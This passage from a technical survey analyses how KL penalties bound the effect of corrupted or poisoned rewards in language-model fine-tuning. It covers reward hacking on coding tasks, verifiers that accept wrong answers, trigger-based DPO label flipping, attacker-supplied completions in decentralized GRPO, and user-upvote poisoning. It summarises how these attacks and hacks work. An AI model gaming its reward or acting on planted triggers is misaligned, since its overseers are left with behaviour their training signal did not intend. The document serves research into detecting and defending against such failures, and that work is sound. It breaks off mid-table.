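gain in true reward ≥ (gain in training reward − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)) / ρ

With ρ = 0.9, a policy that gains 2 units of training reward at a chi-squared divergence of 4 must gain at least 1.25 units of true reward. At a divergence of 100, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

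The theorem suggests a penalty of √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the training reward, multiplied by the square root of the divergence. This rule is hard to use when the poisoned region is rare. If the clean reward has variance 1, an error of 1 on one response in a million lowers the correlation ρ to about 0.9999995. A developer who estimates ρ from 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss the region and measure a perfect correlation, so the rule will set the penalty to zero.

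In their language-model experiment, a small reward model supplied the training reward and a larger one served as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37. The median over five runs was 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL coefficient and 16.94 with the best chi-squared coefficient. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

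Laidlaw and colleagues found a much larger effect in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies trained with a penalty on individual actions did no better than the reference policy, while penalizing the distribution of states and actions over time cut the losses by about a third. Both results held for KL and chi-squared penalties. The two approaches are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

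### How the penalty determines the target

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that the usual argument for forward KL does not carry over to penalties. That argument is about approximating a two-peaked distribution with a single-peaked curve, where minimizing reverse KL settles on one peak and minimizing forward KL spreads over both. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks, and changing the penalty changes the distribution that training aims for, which depends on the reward, the reference policy, the coefficient and the type of penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives a separate optimum for each direction of KL.

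The exponential tilt can never produce a response that has zero probability under the reference policy, but the forward KL optimum can if that response has the highest reward. GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that the usual implementation of GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident. A developer who relies on the exponential tilt to protect against a poisoned reward should therefore check which divergence the code penalizes.

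In their experiments, neither direction of the KL penalty guaranteed variety. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. Across several coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually "1", which the starting model already favored. Forward KL alone did not solve the problem either.

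Changing the reward to give rare good responses the bonus described earlier did help. On open-ended chat prompts, a separate reward model scored the outputs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 1.32 after GRPO, 1.45 with the bonus and a KL penalty, and 1.60 with the bonus and forward KL. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose in the same order, from 3.96 to 4.14 to 4.62. The standard errors are around 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the counts, so it is uncertain whether forward KL is better than KL.

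Evidence from tasks with checkable answers is mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, used forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties to make the model keep rehearsing what it could already do. Models trained this way solved more mathematics and database-query problems, both on the first attempt and within several attempts, and lost less of their ability in other subjects. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than the task required.

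Both comparisons measured task performance, not how the models responded to a wrong reward, so they don't show whether a trained model would move to a rare poisoned region, as the forward KL formula predicts. The formula does imply that, of the penalties in this section, the two that Li, Zhou and colleagues recommend for reducing forgetting protect least against a rare, overrated output.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses forward KL to fit the policy to a chosen target distribution, instead of penalizing distance from the reference policy. Its method, DMPO, scored 43.1% on a set of hard combinatorial problems with images, against 38.4% for GRPO. If such a method targets the exponential tilt and fits it exactly, forward and reverse KL give the same policy, which again assigns 2.2% probability to the one-in-a-million region.

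## Whether training reaches the tilted policy

The tilt formula gives the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective, but a real training run may end at a different policy for four reasons. It stops after a finite number of steps. It learns only from responses that the model samples. It adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. Its code may also compute the wrong gradient for the KL penalty. Some of these factors make responses in a poisoned region rarer than the formula predicts, and others make them more common.

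### Finite training

The simplest update multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and renormalizes. Without a KL penalty, k such steps produce the exponential tilt for β = 1/(kη), so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. Li and colleagues confirmed this on their multiplication task, where 400 steps at η = 0.05 gave exactly the optimum for β = 0.05.

If each step also subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward, the policy is still a tilt after k steps, and an error δ has shifted the region's log-odds by

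(δ/β) × (1 − (1 − ηβ)^k)

With η = 0.05, training completes 87% of the shift in 400 steps at β = 0.1, but only 2% at β = 0.001, where the resulting policy matches the optimum for β ≈ 0.05. Song and Zhu's measurements fit this pattern, since their policies looked like tilts at a higher β than the nominal value only when the nominal β was low.

Ordinary policy gradients increase the probability of rare responses far more slowly than the multiplicative update does. In a model with one adjustable number, or logit, per response, and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits, the gradient for a response's logit is π(y)(r(y) − J), where J is the average reward. The logit of a response that the model seldom produces therefore barely changes. If a prompt has one poisoned response with probability q and one ordinary response that scores δ less, the log-odds of the poisoned response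 grow at the rate 2δq(1 − q). With δ = 1, the poisoned response takes 54 units of training time to rise from 1% to half of all responses, and about 500,000 units to rise from one in a million to half. The multiplicative update would take only three times as long from one in a million as from 1%.

The same gradient breaks the tie property, by which equally rewarded responses keep their relative probabilities at the optimum. Li and colleagues show that the log-ratio of two accepted responses changes at a rate of (π₁ − π₂)(1 − J), so the ratio shifts toward the more common one. In the earlier example, a model gave a correct answer 10% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 2% of the time and a rejected answer the rest of the time. Under the formula, the wrong answer stays at one sixth of accepted responses. If each class is a single response, gradient ascent without a penalty cuts that share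 to 0.9% by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. If the starting rates of the correct and accepted wrong answers are swapped, the wrong answer ends with 99.1% of accepted responses.

An unfinished run can also leave the poisoned region with more probability than it would have at the optimum. When the error is smaller than the region's clean deficit, the optimal policy gives the region less probability than the reference policy does, and a run that stops early makes only part of that reduction.

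### Responses that training never samples

The calculations above use the exact gradient over all possible responses, but real training estimates it from a sample. If no sampled response falls in the poisoned region, the corrupted score doesn't affect the update. The estimate is correct on average across runs, but when the region is rare, most runs get no signal from it and a few get a large one.

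*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, averaging about 59,000 sampled responses each. A region with a probability of one in a million on every prompt would be sampled in only about 6% of runs of that length, assuming its probability stayed the same until it was first sampled. Most of the runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, the optimal policy would give such a region nearly all of the probability for almost any noticeable error in its reward.

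Once a poisoned response appears, even a tiny reward error can produce a large update, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. When the first such response appears depends partly on luck, so identical runs can diverge. Deng and colleagues found that reward hacking began at quite different steps in repeated runs of the same recipe.

They also found that hacking could take over earlier with more responses per prompt, and suggest that rare hacks turn up sooner in larger groups. The comparison supports this only loosely, because they counted time in training steps, and by any given step a run with 64 responses per prompt has produced four times as many responses as a run with 16.

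### One network for all prompts

The optimum for one prompt doesn't depend on the rewards for any other. A neural network can't be trained on each prompt independently, because every update changes weights shared by all prompts.

Li and colleagues built their multiplication task to measure the effect. The policy is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probabilities of all 100 answers to each of the 64 prompts throughout training. The checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer per prompt. In one condition each prompt has its own accepted wrong answer, in another all 64 prompts share the same one, and other conditions lie in between. The checker makes the same number of errors in every condition.

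The formula predicts that this choice has no effect, so wrong answers should stay at their starting share of 12.8% of accepted answers. The table shows the actual change after 400 steps without a KL penalty, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Training method | Each prompt has its own wrong answer | All prompts share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0 points | 0 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10 | +3 |
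| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −10 | +60 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | +21 | +87 |
| GRPO with sampled responses | −10 | +66 |
| Plain gradient ascent | −8 | +87 |

Adam is a common optimizer that rescales each parameter's updates. Under Li and colleagues' selection rule, its learning rate was 0.001, the smallest that nearly maximized the checker's reward. At that rate, the final share of a shared wrong answer varied widely around its average, from 2% to 56% of accepted answers, and the median was below the starting share. With plain gradient ascent, the shared wrong answer took over completely and accuracy fell to zero. Whether a wrong answer's share rises or falls depends on the learning rate, but at every rate where training converged, sharing the answer among more prompts made it more common.

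The mechanism is a tug-of-war between prompts. Policy gradients reward a response by how far its score exceeds the average for its prompt. If the checker accepts a fraction V of the policy's answers, an accepted answer gets 1 − V and a rejected one gets −V. Suppose a fraction u of the prompts accept a particular wrong answer, the policy gives it equally often on all of them, and its gradients are similar everywhere. The average push on that answer is then

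u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

At a pass rate of 50%, training makes a wrong answer more likely if it passes on three quarters of the prompts and less likely if it passes on a quarter. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, training makes both kinds of wrong answer less likely, so an error may become more common early in training and less common later.

In practice the prompts do not count equally. The effect of sharing depends on how much of the model's probability of the wrong answer falls on prompts that accept it, weighted by how similar the gradients are. Li and colleagues tested this with a starting model that gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on every prompt, and varied only which prompts accepted it. Sharing now suppressed the answer whenever any of the prompts rejected it. The calculation covers only part of the interaction, even with measured probabilities and gradients in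 place of the equal ones assumed above, and the part it leaves out was about as large as the part it covers. With the measured values, its sign matched that of the full effect of the other prompts in 93% of averaged measurements and 70% of measurements on single prompts. The simple expression, with a small correction, had the right sign in only 71% and 53%, respectively.

In one control, each prompt had its own copy of the transformer, with the same starting weights. The result no longer depended on how many prompts shared the wrong answer. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the separate copies reduced its share by 9 points and reached 96% accuracy. Separate parameters can still depart from the formula, however. A second control replaced the network with a table of free parameters for each prompt, and at the largest learning rate the wrong answers gained about 16 points whether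 or not prompts shared them. Sharing weights explains why the number of prompts that accept an error matters, but the optimizer and the form of the model separately cause departures from the formula.

### Restoring the prediction with a stronger penalty

Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty in the condition where each prompt had its own wrong answer. Without the penalty, training had lowered the wrong answers' share by 10.4 points. At β = 0.3 the change was zero to three decimal places, as the formula predicts, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

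The formula also accounts for the accuracy. Applied to the distribution that the starting model learned to match, it gives about 82% at β = 0.3, so the small network seems to have reached the tilted policy. If training had removed every rejected answer and kept the original mix of accepted ones, accuracy would have been 87%. So about 11 of the 16 lost points come from bringing back the accepted wrong answers, and the other 5 come from rejected answers that the stronger penalty preserves.

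The penalty therefore helps if training would otherwise have amplified the reference policy's errors, and does harm if training would have suppressed them.

The developer may be unable to tell which case applies. In another experiment, the checker initially accepted two kinds of wrong answer, one shared by all prompts and one specific to each prompt. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, and removing the individual ones led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer could not have detected the lower accuracy from the reward.

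These results all come from a network about 70,000 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its answers are two digits long, so answers with the same error are identical, whereas a language model could make the same kind of error in very different texts. Li and colleagues also planted the wrong answers during supervised training instead of letting the policy discover them. They suggest that their account may explain why hacking grows in some studies of language models and only persists in others, but they have not tested it on those models.

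### When accepted errors grow at the expense of correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general equation for the same competition. They assume exact gradient ascent in small steps, a checker that accepts every correct response, and no KL penalty. Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a response and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let v_H, v_G and v_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of three groups: accepted errors, correct responses and rejected responses. The log-odds of an accepted error against a correct response then change at the rate

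a(1 − a) × [(v_H − v_G)·(v_G − v_N) + h |v_H − v_G|²]

The second term in the brackets, called hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so they reinforce themselves more as they become more common. The first term, leakage, can have either sign. It is positive if the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors errors over correct responses. For example, when the rejected responses resemble the correct ones more than they resemble the errors, training the policy away from them can push it toward the errors.

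In a simulated problem with simple numerical features, leakage and hack bias oppose each other. In one setup, leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at 4h, where h is the share of errors among accepted responses, so the ratio of errors to correct responses rises from the start only if h is above 25%. Moya and colleagues tried three starting values of h. Correctness rose throughout at 10% and fell throughout at 50%. At 30%, it rose at first, because the policy was producing fewer rejected responses, and then fell. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could make correctness rise or fall from the same 30% starting share.

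They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The checker looked only at the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Supervised training had taught the model to solve the task, to copy the hint and to make mistakes that the checker rejects. Twenty rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty then raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4% and cut the share that were correct from 30.5% to 2.2%.

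If correct and copied answers had kept their original ratio, correctness would have risen to about 44%. The policy moved this far from the tie property after only 320 sampled responses. Both effects described above would favor copying, since it started out more common than solving and the checker accepted it on every prompt, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Moya and colleagues reversed the result by randomly checking accepted answers and using the labels to push the policy away from known errors. They added a correction designed to leave the acceptance rate unchanged to first order. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them, using an average of 72 labels per run. They prove that a general guarantee requires some outside information of this kind, because two tasks can differ in which accepted answers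 are correct and still produce identical training records.

A KL penalty guarantees a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference even before training reaches the optimum. Under exact gradient ascent from the reference policy, the KL divergence never exceeds the policy's gain in average reward divided by β, the same limit given earlier for the optimum. The probability of accepted errors can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. Starting from 70% acceptance, this limits the change to 39 percentage points at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the bound exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't restrict the change at all.

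### KL estimators with the wrong gradient

Two common estimators of the KL divergence use the ratio ρ of a sampled token's reference probability to its current probability. K1 is −log ρ and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both equal the KL divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less, but the gradient of such an estimator can still be wrong on average.

Changing the policy affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for each response and how often the model writes that response. Code that adds the estimate to the training loss usually captures only the first effect, and code that subtracts it from the reward captures only the second. Shah and colleagues worked out what remains in each case when the responses come from the current policy. The last column applies their results to a poisoned region with a prior mass of one in a million, no clean deficit, δ = 1 and β = 0.1.

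| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Where the policy is headed |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The stated KL penalty | 2.2% |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | 100%, as with no penalty |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | 90%, if one token decides |
| K3 in the reward | None of these | Training tends to collapse |

K1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, which makes the average gradient of log π zero. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems this way and found that training was unstable at several KL coefficients. Where training was stable, the results resembled those without a penalty.

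GRPO usually puts the K3 estimator in the loss. Its gradient matches that of the forward KL on each next token, given prefixes sampled from the current policy. If a single token decides between the poisoned behavior and the ordinary one, such as a first token that begins a refusal, the earlier result for forward KL applies and the poisoned region's share of the probability approaches 1 − β/δ. Sampling weakens this limited protection. At β = 0.001, the ordinary token keeps a probability of about 0.1%, so the term that pulls the policy back toward it appears in about one sample in a thousand, with a weight of about 1,000.

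With K3 in the reward, the penalty can push in the wrong direction. Suppose training has cut a token's probability to a tenth of its reference value. K1 is then −2.3, which acts as a bonus for using the token and helps restore its probability, whereas K3 is +6.7, which acts as a penalty and makes the token even rarer. Shah and colleagues found that both models collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient they tried.

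K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss, the other stable option. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were higher by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These runs used a checker that compared answers with known solutions, so they show that the choice affects ordinary performance, but its effect on a poisoned reward has to be inferred from theory.

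When training uses responses from an older version of the policy, as large asynchronous systems do, none of the four options gives the exact gradient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilized such training in cases where it was unstable without a penalty.

### Forecasting hacking from the starting model

If the formula held exactly, the starting model's probabilities, the rewards and β would be enough to predict the outcome. Deng and colleagues tested the related question of whether one can predict, before training, when hacking will take over. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks.

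The models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems that had one of two loopholes. In one, the model could pass by writing its own lenient test function. In the other, it could pass by memorizing the examples shown in the problem. A hack received the same reward as a correct solution.

The initial rate of hacking was a poor predictor of the onset. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway point, and changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of responses per problem moved the onset for the same starting model. This doesn't contradict the formula, which gives the optimal policy but not how long training takes to reach it. When hacks and correct solutions earn the same reward, the formula also depends on their ratio on each problem, which can't be read from an overall hacking rate. On a problem that the model almost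 never solves, even rare hacks may outnumber correct solutions. The effect of problem order is harder to reconcile with the idea that training always reaches the optimum, because the optimum doesn't depend on the order.

SimHack, their simulator, starts from each problem's initial probabilities of a correct solution, a hack or anything else. It draws simulated responses and adjusts the log-odds with rules fitted to earlier runs, including rules for how a hack on one problem affects the others. Fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for eight new recipes on the larger one with an average error of 11.3% and a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onsets. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onsets vary widely between runs.

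Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes. This would happen if hacking never reached half of the responses, because every run's onset would then be set to the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

The simulator also helped choose an order for the problems. Four orders selected using the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to hacking sooner than many of the alternatives, perhaps because correct solutions to the hard problems are too rare to compete with hacks late in training.

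Initial probabilities are therefore useful for forecasting, but the forecast also needed about 133 GPU-hours of reference runs in the same environment, with the same pool of problems and loophole. If nobody had noticed that the reward was poisoned, there would be no labeled hacks to fit the forecast to.

### When the formula predicts too much poison, and when too little

The formula is most likely to overstate the effect of a reward error when the error falls on a rare region and the penalty is weak. The predicted shift of δ/β is then very large, but a training run of ordinary length may complete only a small part of it or never sample the region. The effect can be smaller still if the same behavior scores badly on other prompts, or if correct answers were more common from the start.

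The formula is most likely to understate the effect when the model already shows the behavior often and the reward favors it on most prompts. Training then samples the behavior from the first step, and reinforcing it on one prompt reinforces it on others. A wrong answer that the reward accepts can then displace correct answers with the same reward, which the formula rules out. Code that penalizes forward KL, or applies no KL penalty, also allows more poison than the stated coefficient implies. When the reward error is smaller than the clean deficit, a short run is enough to leave more poison than the formula predicts.

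Training may or may not reach the tilted policy when an attack uses a trigger phrase. The reward favors the behavior only on triggered prompts, so gradients from ordinary prompts should oppose it, as they did when the reward accepted a wrong answer to a single multiplication problem. But if the network represents triggered prompts separately enough, their gradients will hardly overlap with those of ordinary prompts, and that resistance will disappear. Li and colleagues propose measuring this overlap in real language models using the gradients of individual prompts.

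## Experiments that vary the KL coefficient when the reward is corrupted

The most direct check on the formula is to train one model at several values of β on the same corrupted reward. The formula predicts that the log-odds of the poisoned region will shift by (δ − g)/β from their value under the reference policy. If the clean deficit g stays constant, plotting the log-odds against 1/β should give a straight line that starts at the reference policy's log-odds, where 1/β is zero. Cutting β to a quarter should quadruple the shift. Two values of β and the starting model are enough to test this, even without knowing the size of the reward error.

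Most published comparisons report only that the bad behavior became more common as β fell. This result agrees with the formula, but it would also follow from any theory in which a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

### An image generator with an incomplete reward

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images from text, on rewards that cover only part of what makes an image good. One reward measured whether the words in the image were correct, and another measured whether the right objects appeared in the right arrangement. An image with perfect lettering and a blurred, noisy background could score very well on the first reward. To detect this, they also scored the images with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

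| Trained on | Measure | Starting model | No penalty | β = 0.01 | GARDO, β = 0.04 on some samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | Task score | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Lettering | Preference score | 9.70 | 8.32 | 9.89 | 9.75 |
| Objects | Task score | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Objects | Preference score | 9.70 | 6.91 | 10.17 | 9.27 |

Without a penalty, the preference score fell below the starting model's on both tasks. With β = 0.01, it rose slightly above the starting model's, which is the direction the formula implies. But the penalized runs learned less of the task in the same number of steps. An unpenalized run stopped at a task score of 0.81 might also have kept its image quality.

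A counting task allows a rough check of the predicted linear relation between the shift in log-odds and 1/β, although its reward was not obviously corrupted. After 2,000 steps, accuracy had risen from 28% to 41% at β = 0.04 and to 56% at β = 0.01. The log-odds shifts are 0.58 and 1.19, so reducing β to a quarter of its value about doubled the shift instead of quadrupling it. Unfinished training would produce this pattern, because a run with a weaker penalty has further to go. Averaging over prompts could also distort the relation.

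He and colleagues found that even with no KL penalty, dividing rewards by their standard deviation lowered the preference score, from 8.32 to 8.11 on lettering and from 6.91 to 6.73 on objects. The division doesn't change which images score highest for a prompt, so the tilting formula doesn't explain the drop, which must come from the path of training. They suggest that when all the images in a group score almost the same, the division magnifies meaningless differences.

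Their own method, GARDO, applies the penalty to only about 10% of samples. It picks the images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. An idealized version shows why this could work. Suppose the penalty always applies to the same set of outputs and to no others. As long as the optimal policy gives some probability to outputs outside the set, it multiplies the reference probability of each penalized output by

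exp((r − r_best)/β − 1)

where r_best is the highest reward outside the set. An overrated image that only ties with the best honest one then gets 37% of its reference probability, at any β. An overrated image that the other two reward models also like escapes the penalty completely.

GARDO also resets the reference policy and gives extra weight to varied images, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of selective penalties. Without the extra weight, the preference scores were 9.22 and 8.61, both below the starting model's.

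### Completions supplied by an attacker

In decentralized training, several participants each run a copy of a model, exchange the completions they generate and update their copies on the pooled batch. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied GRPO in this setting with four participants, one of them an attacker. The other three trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school math, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker submitted correct solutions that began with an irrelevant phrase.

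Without a KL penalty, the honest models were writing the phrase in almost every answer within about 40 updates. The researchers report that adding a penalty with β = 0.01 or 0.1 gave minimal protection. It also impaired learning when there was no attacker.

The reward never favored the phrase, because a correct answer earned 1 with or without it. Under the formula, the share of correct answers containing the phrase would stay at its reference level, which is practically zero, for every β. This result therefore doesn't show that the KL penalty is weak against poisoning.

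The likely explanation is that the attacker supplies completions directly. In ordinary GRPO, a response's average effect on the update is proportional to how often the policy samples it. Here the attacker decides how often it appears, but the update is computed as if the policy had sampled it. A text that the policy would write once in a million samples can make up a quarter of the batch, which makes its effect 250,000 times too strong. Weighting each completion by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the attacker would remove this factor.

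The update therefore includes a kind of supervised training on the attacker's text. Suppose that, early in training, all the honest completions are wrong and the attacker's quarter of the batch is correct. Each of the attacker's completions is then 1.73 standard deviations above the average, and together they contribute a push of 0.43. If these conditions persisted, the probability q of the phrase would settle where

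0.43/q = β × (log-odds of q − log-odds of prior mass)

With a prior mass of one in a million, q is about 4% at β = 1, 33% at β = 0.1 and almost 100% at β = 0.01. These figures ignore averaging over tokens, and the push weakens as the honest models start answering correctly. A penalty strong enough to stop the phrase would also stop most useful learning.

Other results from Blagoev and colleagues support this explanation. In control runs with the same reward and only honest participants, the phrase was significantly rarer. One defense stopped the phrase attack without changing the reward, by rejecting any completion that contained a token outside the honest model's 50 most likely tokens at that point.

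The same filter failed against an attack that taught models that 2 + 2 = 5, probably because "5" was likely enough to pass. It also failed when the attacker drew 80 completions per question from the trained model and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward, which more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers. The policy could have generated all of these completions, and the attacker changed only how often they were used in the update.

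### Why β has two roles in DPO

Several comparisons of β come from DPO, where β is the KL coefficient of the underlying objective and also affects how training fits the labels. For one pair of responses, the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much training has raised the log-ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. The predicted probability of the label is σ(βΔ), so β determines how much a given change in the policy changes that prediction.

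The second role of β matters only until training has fitted the labels, after which the policy is the reference policy tilted by the fitted reward. Before then, the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), so a smaller β weakens each update but lets the updates continue for longer. With a separate reward model, by contrast, changing β does not change the fitted reward.

When the labels are unanimous and plain gradient descent adjusts Δ directly, the value after training time t satisfies

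βΔ + e^(βΔ) = 1 + β²t

| Training time | Δ at β = 0.1 | Δ at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 |

In a short run, the larger β moves the policy further, the opposite of what the formula predicts. But optimizers such as Adam and RMSprop rescale their updates, which cancels most of the leading factor of β, so with them a smaller β should usually move the policy further even early on. A DPO run that matches the formula's prediction may therefore reflect β's effect on the speed of fitting rather than the location of the optimum.

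### Flipped labels and confident errors

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on preferences for harmless answers after adding a trigger to some prompts and flipping the labels for those prompts. With 4% and 5% of the data poisoned, a lower β made the model more harmful when the trigger appeared. The researchers think this happened because a lower β leaves the model freer to move away from its starting point.

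The direction of the effect agrees with the formula, but the study's measurements can't be used to test it. The study reports average harm ratings from GPT-4 and average scores from a clean reward model, and neither gives the probability of a harmful answer. It also doesn't report the size of the reward error that the flipped labels imply.

At a fixed β of 0.1, the harm rating depended heavily on which labels were flipped. Flipping a random 0.5% of the labels, about 212 pairs, produced a rating of 2.26 out of 5 after five passes over the data. Flipping the labels on the 0.5% of pairs whose two responses a cleanly trained DPO model separated most strongly produced a rating of 3.42. β and the percentage of poisoned data are therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

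In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report exact numbers for three KL coefficients, but they used ordinary, unpoisoned preference data. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs, then asked it 22,267 factual questions. A confident error is a wrong answer whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of at least 95%. The margin is the difference between the logits of the two most likely first tokens, which equals the log-ratio of their probabilities.

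| | Confident errors | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 3.609 | 47.8% |
| β = 0.20 | 1,595 | 3.785 | 47.4% |
| β = 0.10 | 1,630 | 3.902 | 47.2% |
| β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 4.071 | 46.8% |

Confident errors rose by 106, or about 0.5% of all questions, as β fell from 0.20 to 0.05. Plotted against 1/β, the three counts lie almost exactly on a straight line. But that line reaches about 1,560 errors at 1/β = 0, whereas the starting model made 1,615. The study also reports 1,641 errors for another DPO comparison at β = 0.10 with the same model and number of pairs, so small differences may be noise.

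The margin is closer to what the formula describes. It grew by 0.18, 0.29 and 0.46 from the starting model. If the reward gap is constant, the formula predicts growth in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and the actual ratio is about 1 : 1.7 : 2.6. As in the counting task, the weaker penalties produced a smaller share of the predicted shift.

Longer training had a larger effect than a lower β. With standard DPO, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass over the data to 2,409 after eight, then fell to 2,137 after ten. Huang and colleagues propose capping βΔ to stop DPO from widening margins without limit. With the cap, confident errors stayed between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three values of β. This is puzzling because a cap on βΔ allows a larger Δ when β is smaller. The study did not measure a reward error or the starting model's probability of each wrong answer.

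### A bias that comes with better answers

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how a policy can corrupt its own reward. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing a common phrase with both good answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI" and bad answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses by quality. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human labelers showed a similar pattern.

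The keyword's overall rate rose from 19.4% before further training to 100% under both PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO. Each method used only one KL coefficient β, 0.001 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of changing β.

On pairs of responses with similar content, the reward model gave an average score of 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it. From this gap of 0.61 alone, the formula predicts a keyword rate of 99.1% at β = 0.1 and practically 100% at β = 0.001. The PPO result agrees, but almost any positive gap would give the same prediction at β = 0.001.

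The gap also leaves out the difference in quality. The answers with the keyword were better, so their clean deficit was negative and they could become more common without any reward error. The researchers checked this with four public reward models that slightly preferred the version without the keyword when the content was similar. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses still made the keyword more common, but the increase disappeared when responses with and without the keyword were about equally good.

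Two other models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, had no such link between the keyword and quality. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models for them on the same biased pairs and then ran PPO. At the checkpoints with the best win rates, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. If the reward gap was again about 0.6, optimal policies would have these rates at β = 0.7 for Qwen and β = 1.7 for Llama. With β = 0.001, both models would have only just begun to approach the optimum.

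### The starting rate at a fixed coefficient

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) also kept β fixed, at 0.1, but measured how often the starting model chose the poisoned answer. Their attacker is an ordinary user who asks the model to pick at random between a true and a false statement, then upvotes the false one. They trained the model with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes.

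When 10% of 2,000 examples promoted facts about an invented animal, Zephyr-7B chose the false statement in 51% of two-option questions, up from 5%. The rate reached 65% when the attacker's prompt also included the question. These are shifts of 3.0 and 3.6 in log-odds. The same shifts would raise an answer's probability from one in a million to only 20 or 35 in a million.

That may explain why the attack did poorly in open-ended answers. The model did not repeat the invented facts even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned, and repeated them in 16% of answers when half of 10,000 were poisoned. Insecure code was much easier to promote. With the original 10% of 2,000 examples poisoned, the model disabled a security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Programmers do this often enough that the model probably had a fair chance of doing it before the attack. However, Hillel and colleagues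 don't report starting rates for the open-ended tasks, which also differ from two-option questions in other ways.

Clean data offered little protection. On false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still raised the success rate from 34% before the attack to 73%. One reason is that, under the formula, feedback on unrelated prompts doesn't change the best policy for the poisoned ones.

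### Which experiments test the formula

Li and colleagues could test the predicted share of wrong answers in their small multiplication network because they knew the reward error, β and the starting probabilities. A stronger penalty restored that share. Dandapanthula and colleagues also knew all three in their sycophancy experiment, but they computed the tilted policy instead of training one. Each study of a larger model lacks at least one measurement needed for such a test.

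| Study | β | Reward error | Prior mass | Result |
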